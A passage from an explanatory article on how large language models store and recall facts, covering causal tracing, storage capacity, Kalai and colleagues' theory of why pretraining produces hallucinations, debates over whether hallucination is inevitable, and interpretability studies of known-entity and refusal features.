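# Hallucination, model drift and machine unlearning in large language models

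## How a language model learns, stores and recalls facts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process until it has produced an answer or a whole document. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now consult them as they would an encyclopaedia. The models have three well-known faults when used this way. They state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which researchers call hallucination. Their answers to the same question can change over time, which is called drift. Developers also struggle to remove specific facts or texts from a model, a problem studied in a field called machine unlearning. All three faults have much to do with how a model stores what it has learned.

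### From training text to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. The numbers that govern these transformations are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by present standards, has eight billion.

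Suppose the training corpus contains the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the words up to "downtown" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The weights start out random, so "Seattle" gets about one chance in 50,000. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In base 2, the penalty is 15.6 bits for one chance in 50,000 and 1 bit for an even chance. The procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then moves on to the next piece of text. It keeps no copy of the sentence. Training on other pages that mention the Space Needle shifts the weights in a similar direction, while training on unrelated pages shifts the same weights in other directions.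 After trillions of tokens, the model assigns "Seattle" a high probability in that position.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. If asked where the Space Needle is, it may well add another quiz question instead of answering. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on sample conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the life cycle of these systems, describes pretraining and fine-tuning as the two key stages of development. The assistant produces "Seattle" by the same calculation as the base model, one token at a time, and for most facts it uses information stored in the weights during pretraining.

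### How recall seems to work

Each layer of a model has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The feed-forward part, also called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention and m(l) that of the feed-forward part.

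The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes reading them as an associative memory, a store that returns an item when it receives something resembling the item's label, or key. In the formula FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the stored values. A key that matches the incoming vector x gets a large coefficient, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. The researchers took 160 keys from a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. But a layer's output usually combines many memories. A typical passage activated between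 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked next token was not the top-ranked token of any single memory.

The Space Needle example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact enters the calculation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt several times. In a clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all the internal vectors. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives the right answer. They then repeat the corrupted run, put back one saved vector at one layer and position, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Over 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer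 by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Putting back a single vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 of those points. At that token, putting back feed-forward contributions restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store the facts about a subject, and conjectured that any one of those layers could hold any fact.

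Geva and colleagues then traced how GPT-2 and the six-billion-weight GPT-J get from a subject's name to the answer. In their account, the early feed-forward parts add a wide range of related information to the vector at the end of "Space Needle". The words that express the question, "is in downtown", pass their information to the last position of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then extracts from the subject's vector the one attribute that fits the question. In GPT-2 the enriched vector for "Iron Man" lay close to tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When the researchers switched off the early feed-forward parts, the share of related tokens near a subject's vector fell by about 88 per cent, against less than 30 per cent when they switched off attention. In 68.2 per cent of queries, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token.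 Attention had raised it from about thousandth place in the subject's own vector. In about a third of these cases, an attention component stored the link between subject and attribute in its own weights, which counts against the idea that feed-forward layers are the only store.

This is still the usual account, but it rests on small, old models and on questions they answered correctly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the key-value reading but presents it as "one interpretation". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward parts are important in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in Alibaba's Qwen-type models.

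*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers took 2,000 facts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tested which layers must process a name before the model can give the answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed some layers vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the models had finished the necessary processing of the name after about five of Llama's 32 layers and eight of Qwen's 36, which agrees with the older work in placing this step early. But most facts needed several layers, and the necessary layers were not adjacent in a third of Llama's cases and more than three quarters of Qwen's. For about 80 per cent of facts, the researchers also found a different,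 deeper set of layers that sufficed. They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading", but leave open whether a model normally uses the deeper layers this way or does so only when an experimenter blocks the usual route. The finding that models enrich the subject early and extract the attribute later has therefore held up better than the idea that each fact has a fixed place.

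Storage also overlaps within a layer. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which "Michael" and "Jordan" combine into one internal feature, whose outgoing weights lead to "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Real models are less tidy because they represent far more features than they have neurons (the individual units of a layer). This is called superposition, and it means that each feature is spread over many neurons, which it shares with many other features.

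### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. These details were drawn mostly at random, so a model had to store them to answer correctly. The information in such data is easy to count. For example, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits. After training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the information in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The figure stayed close to 2 even in models without feed-forward parts,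 another sign that facts don't have to be stored in one particular part of a model.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used another method to estimate capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings and measured how many bits each model saved in encoding them. The saving levelled off once a model was full. With ordinary text, models that reached this limit began to store general patterns in place of the details of single passages. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which uses random labels and a different family of small models, gives only about 0.78 bits per weight. The figure therefore depends on the model and on what it has to store, and these experiments do not establish it for the largest commercial systems. The order of magnitude is enough for the argument here. Morris and colleagues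 mention a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot keep most of its training text word for word.

Whether a model stores a fact depends largely on how often the fact occurs in the training data. Each occurrence changes the weights slightly, and a rare fact has few chances to be stored before other text changes the same weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the number of exposures per fact from 1,000 to 100, storage fell from 2 bits per weight to 1. When they mixed in seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker at the start of the useful passages, comparable to a trusted web domain, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

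The same dependence appears in models that learned from real text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that the quality of recall for scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in model size and topic frequency taken together. At the bottom of the curve models fabricate references from a template, in the middle recall improves steadily, and at the top it levels off. The curve accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation among 16 models, and other factors account for the rest. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity to 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor. Some of that regularity comes from the design, since Li dropped questions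 that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed. Stronger evidence for the role of size is that newer models did no better than older ones of equal size. Better training methods can make a small model reason well, but they cannot supply obscure facts.

### The three problems

A **hallucination** is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. Li's example is Hackergame, a Chinese student hacking contest. In May 2024, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was right that the contest exists, but the challenge names it gave were made up. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. The calculation that yields "Seattle" also yields a probability for every token when the weights hold nothing on the subject, and a challenge title in the right style can easily have the highest probability. The alternative is abstention, an answer such as "I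 don't know".

**Drift** has several meanings. A company can alter or replace the model behind a product name, so that the same request gets a different answer. A model can also become outdated, because its training data stop at a knowledge cutoff and what was true then may be false now. Further training can change the model and sometimes make it lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. People also use "drift" for a shift in a model's behaviour during one long conversation, although in that case the weights stay the same and only the text given to the model grows.

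**Machine unlearning** means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influence it, without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal definition, which divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should remain. The unlearned model is compared with one trained on the retain set alone, and unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of possible models as that retraining. This definition is hard to apply to language models because a request often concerns a fact, and nobody can list all the records the model learned it from. Xu and colleagues also distinguish removal from suppression, in which a model stops giving an answer that someone may still be able to recover from its weights.

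A language model's weights have no index of facts. A database would store the Space Needle's city in a row with a known address, where it could be looked up, corrected or deleted, and a search that found no row would show that the fact was missing. A model has no such entry to check before it produces the next token, although its internal vectors carry some indication of how much it has stored about a name. Updating the model for a new mayor or a changed border means adjusting weights that also serve other facts, and even successfully tracing the layers a fact passes through does not reliably show where to edit it. Deleting a fact also means changing shared weights, and the model may be able to recall the fact by more than one route.

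## Why pretraining produces false statements

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its corpus, whether or not the text is true, and the model keeps predicting even when it lacks a fact. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), whose central claim is that standard pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in its corpus were true.

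The claim needs a proof because some language models never err. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free corpus. But neither model approximates human writing well, which is the aim of pretraining. The proof therefore has to show that a model that approximates its training text well will also produce errors.

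### Generating statements and judging them

Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. It assigns a probability to every statement, so one can accept statements whose probability is above a chosen threshold and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues call this classification task the Is-It-Valid problem, and they show that a model that classifies badly must also generate errors.

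Suppose there is a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements V and errors E. The test for the classifier draws half its items from the training text, all of them valid, and the other half at random from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Corollary 1 of the paper then reads:

err ≥ 2 · err(IIV) − |V|/|E| − δ

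- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err(IIV) is the classifier's error rate on the test. Pure guessing gives 1/2.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold, and compare the total probability the model gives them with their share of the training text. The difference, without its sign, is δ.

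The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. Suppose these make up 30 per cent of the training text, and so 15 per cent of the test. If δ is zero, 30 per cent of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. When |E| is much larger than |V|, nearly all of the 30 per cent must therefore be errors.

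The formula's minimum can be very close to a model's true error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. A model with no information about the date gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the classifier's error rate is 1/2, and δ is zero. The formula therefore gives a minimum of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73 per cent.

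### Why the calibration term is small

Calibration is usually a demanding standard. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. The term δ requires agreement at only one threshold. Even a model that had learned nothing about language and assigned every statement the same probability would meet this requirement.

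Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises the average logarithmic penalty on the training text. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold. Multiply the model's probabilities for all of them by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the penalty changes with s at the rate

(probability the model gives to A) − (share of A in the training text)

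and the size of this slope is exactly δ. If the model gives A too much probability, lowering s slightly reduces the penalty, and if it gives A too little, raising s does. A model with a large δ has therefore missed an easy improvement. Training should find it, as long as the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

This reasoning is about what training tends towards, and Kalai and colleagues offer limited direct evidence for it. They reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that shows the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

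The bound may not constrain a badly calibrated model. If the training text always answers a question but the model always replies "I don't know", δ equals 1 and the formula no longer implies a minimum error rate.

### Facts that appear only once

The classifier does well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and badly where there is none. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the facts are arbitrary. Each prompt, such as a request for one person's birthday, has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. The training text sometimes contains the answer and sometimes an abstention such as "I don't know".

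A model can learn such an answer only by seeing it. The answers it hasn't seen could as well have been drawn after training, so the classifier can do no better than chance on them. The factor of 2 in Corollary 1 then turns the classifier's error rate of one half into near-certain error by the model on those facts. Overall, the model's rate of false statements must be about as high as the probability that a new example from the same source would contain an answer missing from the training data.

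Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates the probability that the next observation will be something not yet seen. The estimate is the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. This works because an observation removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive, and it is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it occurred once.

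Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples N. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and two obituaries each give someone else's, the singleton rate is 2/10, although two of the three people are singletons. The paper's introduction blurs this difference when it speaks of the share of "birthday facts" that appear once. The theorem itself holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

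err ≥ sr − 2/min|E(c)| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E(c)| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong birthdays for each person, the second term is about 0.005. The third term allows for chance variation in the training sample. With a million training examples it is 0.118, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 0.08 before subtracting δ. With a hundred million it is 0.015, and the minimum rises to about 0.18, again before subtracting δ. With only 100,000 examples the third term exceeds 0.3, which is more than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no positive minimum.

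Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. They construct one that stores every answer in the training data. When it has no date for a person, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. With a hundred million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20. The model perfectly distinguishes the birthdays it has from those it lacks, but it still invents dates because it imitates text that usually gives one.

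OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". The theorem, however, doesn't require the model to give any one false answer a high probability. A date generated with a probability of 1 in 365 looks the same in the output as one generated with a probability near 1.

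The theorem also counts only facts that the model never saw. It uses singletons to estimate how many there are, and the proof does not require the model to get the singletons themselves wrong. A real model will also forget many singletons, because storage depends on repetition, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed.

### Other causes

Corollary 1 applies not only when a classifier fails because facts are missing, but also when it fails for other reasons, such as using the wrong kind of model for the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives the same next-word probabilities for both, although "her mind" should follow the first and "his mind" the second. It must therefore be wrong at least half the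 time on these prompts, however much text it is trained on.

Letter counting is a modern example. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, DeepSeek-V3's error came from the model itself rather than from missing information.

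Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message says, have definite answers that no computer can find in a reasonable time. A model that answers them anyway will mostly be wrong. Unfamiliar prompts can also cause errors. The question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead appears in few texts, so a model may give the answer that would fit a more ordinary comparison. Real corpora also contain errors, including popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and a base model reproduces them. Kalai and colleagues leave this cause out of their proof because they want to show that a model trained on clean data would still make errors. Post-training reduces some of these inherited errors.

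### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They argue that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training, using the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of it. If the models are listed as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2 and so on, the true answer to s0 can be defined as something other than the output of h0, the true answer to s1 as something other than the output of h1, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong on at least one input, including larger or better-trained models, because they are also on the list. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*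 (2025) gives a stronger result, that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers for which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs.

These proofs establish less than the word "inevitable" suggests. They define the truth so that it contradicts the models, which leaves open whether a model has to err about chemistry or birthdays. They also don't show that errors are frequent, since infinitely many inputs can still be a negligible share of the questions people ask. And they have to count abstention as an error on at least some inputs, because otherwise a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

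Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, whose correct answers don't have to be invented for the proof. The problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, one could list those programs with their correct answers, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting problem. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, but this holds only if it has to answer yes or no.

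Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers what it can and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. By Corollary 1 such a system must be badly calibrated, but an assistant need not imitate the statistics of its training text. Vempala, a co-author, says in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

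### What abstention costs

The database avoids falsehoods by answering very little, and several results concern this trade-off between breadth and validity. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language and is never told which strings are invalid. Work from the 1960s had shown that such a learner can't in general identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can reach a point after which it generates only new, valid strings. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

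Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They used the framework of Kalai and Vempala (2024), which had no prompts or abstentions. They found that if a model assigns any probability to statements outside its training data, it hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the maximum number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. Since facts are rare among plausible statements, this lower bound is close to 1, whether or not the model is calibrated.

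The result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which excludes learning a general rule. It therefore applies well to birthdays but poorly to arithmetic, since a calculator can output a correct sum that appears in no training text. The result also does not rule out a system that can check its own output.

A model needs memory to abstain at the right times, even when the questions are about birthdays. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers a case where the training data contain every fact and everything else counts as false, so a model only has to recognise what was in its training data. To accept all the facts and no more than a fraction ε of the falsehoods, it must store at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it will accept about one falsehood in 1,000. Since each birthday has 364 wrong dates, that is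 roughly one false date for every three people.

Guo and Li consider a model that is short of memory, has to estimate how likely each statement is to be true, and is scored with the usual logarithmic penalty. They prove that its best strategy is to give high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some of the falsehoods, rather than to be generally unsure. They report this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger models fine-tuned on invented identification numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs).

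A stricter threshold for answering helps, but the model then withholds true answers too. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a minimum for the share of falsehoods accepted, β, when a model accepts a share α of the facts and has R bits of information per fact:

β ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

Here h(α) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability α, and is 1 bit at α = 1/2. With 10 bits per fact and α = 1, the minimum is about one in 1,000. If the model accepts only half the facts, the minimum drops to about one in four million. Both papers assume random facts and an enormous number of possible falsehoods, so these figures are not predictions for a real assistant. They do support Kalai and colleagues' reply that abstention can make hallucination very rare, but they also show that a model with limited memory achieves this by refusing questions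 it was taught to answer.

### How well the assumptions hold

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that facts are independent of one another. They expect errors in the data to make the problem worse, which seems reasonable, but they don't prove it. They expect the same of multiple wordings, but paraphrase also makes the singleton rate hard to apply. A birthday may appear once in an obituary and again in a table, and the theorem doesn't specify whether to count these as two appearances of one fact.

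Independence is the assumption most likely to make the estimate too high, because many facts are partly predictable from others. A person's name and profession, for example, are clues to where they were born, so a model that has learned such regularities will guess better than chance about people it has never read about. The theorem therefore suits birthdays and telephone numbers much better than birthplaces.

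Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records that listed actors, title, director, genre and year. By changing how often records were repeated, they varied the share of singletons from 0 to 100 per cent. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A rate of half the singleton share is consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the minimum hallucination rate, because miscalibration rose along with the share of singletons. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a qualitative guide.

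They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by about 40 per cent and left accuracy roughly unchanged. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. So miscalibration can lower the rate of falsehoods, as the theory allows, but not reliably.

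The experiments used small models and artificial facts, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in a commercial system. The review process was also not entirely separate from the theory, since the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which matches Kalai and Vempala. Evidence from real text points the same way as the experiments. *Predictable Confabulations* found that models invent more references on topics that are rare in their training data.

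A different objection is that the theory is unnecessary. In his blog post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott argues that language models learn to produce fluent language and that nobody should expect them to separate true statements from false ones. He compares them to a 3D printer, which can make an intricate object but cannot judge whether it is fit for a purpose. Kalai and colleagues would agree that the training text carries no labels for true and false. But Abbott's explanation applies equally to Einstein's birthday, which large models rarely get wrong, and to the birthday of someone with a single obituary, while the singleton theorem accounts for the difference between them.

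## What happens inside a model when it makes something up

In theory, a model could distinguish the birthdays it has stored from those it lacks and still invent the missing ones. Real models seem to make a rough version of this distinction. Their internal vectors differ consistently between names they have learned a lot about and names they have not. Researchers have changed that part of the vectors to make models decline questions they could answer, and answer questions they would otherwise have declined. Most of these studies call declining to answer "refusal".

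### Tools for reading internal states

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict something about its answer, such as whether it will be true. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain relevant information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder breaks the vectors into parts that people can interpret. Single neurons rarely have one clear meaning, because of superposition. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few of them:

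x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a direction, each a is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in reconstructing x and for the number of directions it uses, so most of the strengths are zero. Researchers work out what a direction, or feature, represents by looking at the passages that activate it. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its vectors while it runs.

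An attribution graph shows which features were active on a single prompt and how they influenced later features and the next token. To make these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to build a replacement for its feed-forward layers, as described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The replacement is imperfect, and it copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

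### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They scored each feature separately on each type of entity by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did, or the reverse when looking for a marker of unknown entities. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types and chose those at the top, which favours features that respond to familiarity in general over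 those that work only for films or cities.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, one feature responded to Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

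Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, then tested them with 100 questions about unknown entities in the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse nearly all of the questions, and altering the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it did make the model invent information about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, instead of refusing to answer.

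Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a distinction that already existed after pretraining. The intervention was forceful, since the added direction was about twice as long as the vector it changed. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The known-entity and unknown-entity features also influence recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the upper-layer attention components that extract the requested attribute gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this weight, even for a known name, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. An unfamiliar name thus seems both to make refusal more likely and to weaken the step that would retrieve an answer.

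A model can recognize a name and still lack the particular fact needed to answer a question. Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from an older chat model, Gemma 2B, leaving out refusals. The best feature they found responds in ordinary text to phrases such as "remains under investigation". It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.73, the feature is useful, but many wrong answers score no higher on it than right ones.

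### When refusal is the default

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked which sport he plays in a user message, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

In the attribution graph for this reply, two groups of features compete. One pushes the model to name a sport. The other, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushes it to begin with "I apologize" and has the stronger effect. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group directly, so the model's default is to refuse, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect, and they too seem to be active by default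 whenever a name appears.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The path that leads to naming a sport then produces the answer, "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by intervening in both prompts. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the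 mechanism.

The researchers also examined a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

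In the Batson prompt, the known-answer features were inactive, and activating them made the model invent a paper. In the Karpathy prompt, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to override the model's default refusal, even though the model could not give a correct title.

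Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such misfires to cases where Claude recognizes a person's name but has no other information about them. The Karpathy case is less extreme, since the model chose a paper from the right field, which made its false answer more plausible. If this account is correct, invented answers should be especially common for people whose names are familiar enough to suppress refusal but whose details are too rare for the model to have stored. A handful of examples cannot confirm this prediction.

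Lindsey and colleagues also report that their published examples are successes, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a single graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method that can search every neuron in the feed-forward layers at once. They took general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampled ten answers to each from the model under study. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without refusing. They used GPT-4o to separate the words that contained the answer, such as a person's name, from filler such as "The answer is".

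For each neuron j, the researchers measured its contribution to the layer's output:

contribution of neuron j = ‖h(j)‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the output vector of the feed-forward part, h(j) is the portion from neuron j, and the bars denote a vector's length. They averaged this number over the answer words and, separately, over the other words. Then they trained a classifier to distinguish answer words in false replies from everything else, with a penalty that drives most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

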